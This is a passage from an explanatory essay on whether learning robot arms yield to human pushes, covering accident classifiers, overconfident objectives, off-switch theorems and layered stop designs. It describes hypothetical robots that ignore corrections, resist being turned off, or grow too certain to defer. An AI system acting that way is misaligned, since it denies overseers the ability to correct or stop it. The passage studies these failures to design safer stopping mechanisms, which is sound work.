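A classifier's "accident" label becomes dangerous when the robot uses it as a reason to carry on, because the robot may then create its own evidence that people don't mean their pushes. Suppose it tests each push by continuing and seeing whether the person pushes again. In the quieter kitchen, 18 of every 26 pushes are real corrections. If people give up after 10 of those, the robot records 18 accidents and only 8 corrections. It then calculates that continuing after a push is worth

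(18 × 2 − 8 × 4) / 26 = +0.15

when the true figure is −2.15. From then on it has a reason to ignore every push, which will probably make more people give up. The numbers are invented, but some participants in the StROL study did stop correcting robots that failed to respond.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) defines an off switch as functional if the machine is off after it waits for the person and receives an "off" command. A push-to-stop function fails this test whenever a classifier discards the push before it reaches the brakes.

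The layered policy avoids the problem because the robot stops its arm before classifying the push. It still needs a threshold below which it ignores forces too small to distinguish from sensor noise, but engineers can set that threshold in advance and test it, and it doesn't change with what the robot has learned about its user.

The drawback is frequent pauses. If 900 of 1,000 contacts are accidental and each causes a five-second pause, the arm loses 75 minutes. An owner who finds this maddening may turn the sensitivity down, and that setting, rather than the classifier, then makes the arm ignore people.

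### A robot that is too sure of its objective

Even when accidental pushes are rare, an overconfident robot can keep moving after a push when it should stop. Suppose the arm puts the probability that its motion is good at 0.99, when it is really 0.8. In the quieter kitchen, it calculates that continuing after a push is worth +1.5. It would ignore pushes once its confidence rose above about 95%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be difficult to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

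A robot can become overconfident as it learns. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) discusses an objection MIRI raised to relying on uncertainty. Once a machine has learned everything it expects to learn from people, it has no further reason to defer to them, even if its conclusions are wrong. The Kalman filter for learning from corrections carries the same risk on a small scale, since it can grow more certain while still wrong. If a robot used the filter's uncertainty to decide whether to yield, each correction could make it less likely to yield to the next.

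A robot can also be uncertain about the wrong thing. Soares and colleagues imagine a machine that maximises people's internal satisfaction and is unsure only about which drugs produce the most of it. It would learn more about drugs but resist attempts to turn it off. A robot carrying coffee might likewise be unsure how low to hold the cup but certain that only height matters.

Weighing the evidence doesn't protect the person here, because the mistaken estimate also determines how much weight the push gets. A separate halting layer protects the person during the trip, but it doesn't make the robot learn faster, so the person may have to stop the same mistake every morning. Frequent halts that the robot's model can't explain could at least prompt the robot to lower its confidence, much as Milli and colleagues propose for unexplained orders.

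### Theorems, arguments and real arms

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| An uncertain robot gains by deferring to someone who always chooses well | Theorem, provided that asking is free and the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows |
| With an error-prone person, a robot that has no uncertainty never gains by deferring | Theorem |
| Blind obedience is best only when the person is perfectly rational | Theorem, provided that the robot's model of the person is correct |
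| A robot with missing features disobeys too much | Simulations by Milli and colleagues |
| A small, separate stop module protects people from errors elsewhere | Design argument with worked examples by Carey |
| Any push should halt or deflect the arm, but only well-supported pushes should teach it | Design argument |
| People can teach a real arm by pushing it | User studies by Losey and colleagues |

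The theorems describe simplified games in which the robot knows for certain that the person has chosen to stop it. The push example applies the same arithmetic to contact, but its probabilities and values are invented.

Engineers have tested parts of the layered policy on physical robots. Arms have yielded to pushes while learning from them, and have stopped at any touch until someone tapped them to continue. These studies measured how well the robots learned, recognised signals or handled contact, but didn't test whether an arm would still stop when its software had wrongly concluded that the contact was accidental.

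Researchers could compare the three policies directly by running each on the same arm in a busy room, with a deliberate error in the arm's reward function. They could measure how long people took to stop the arm, how much work was lost to accidental halts, and how many people gave up pushing.
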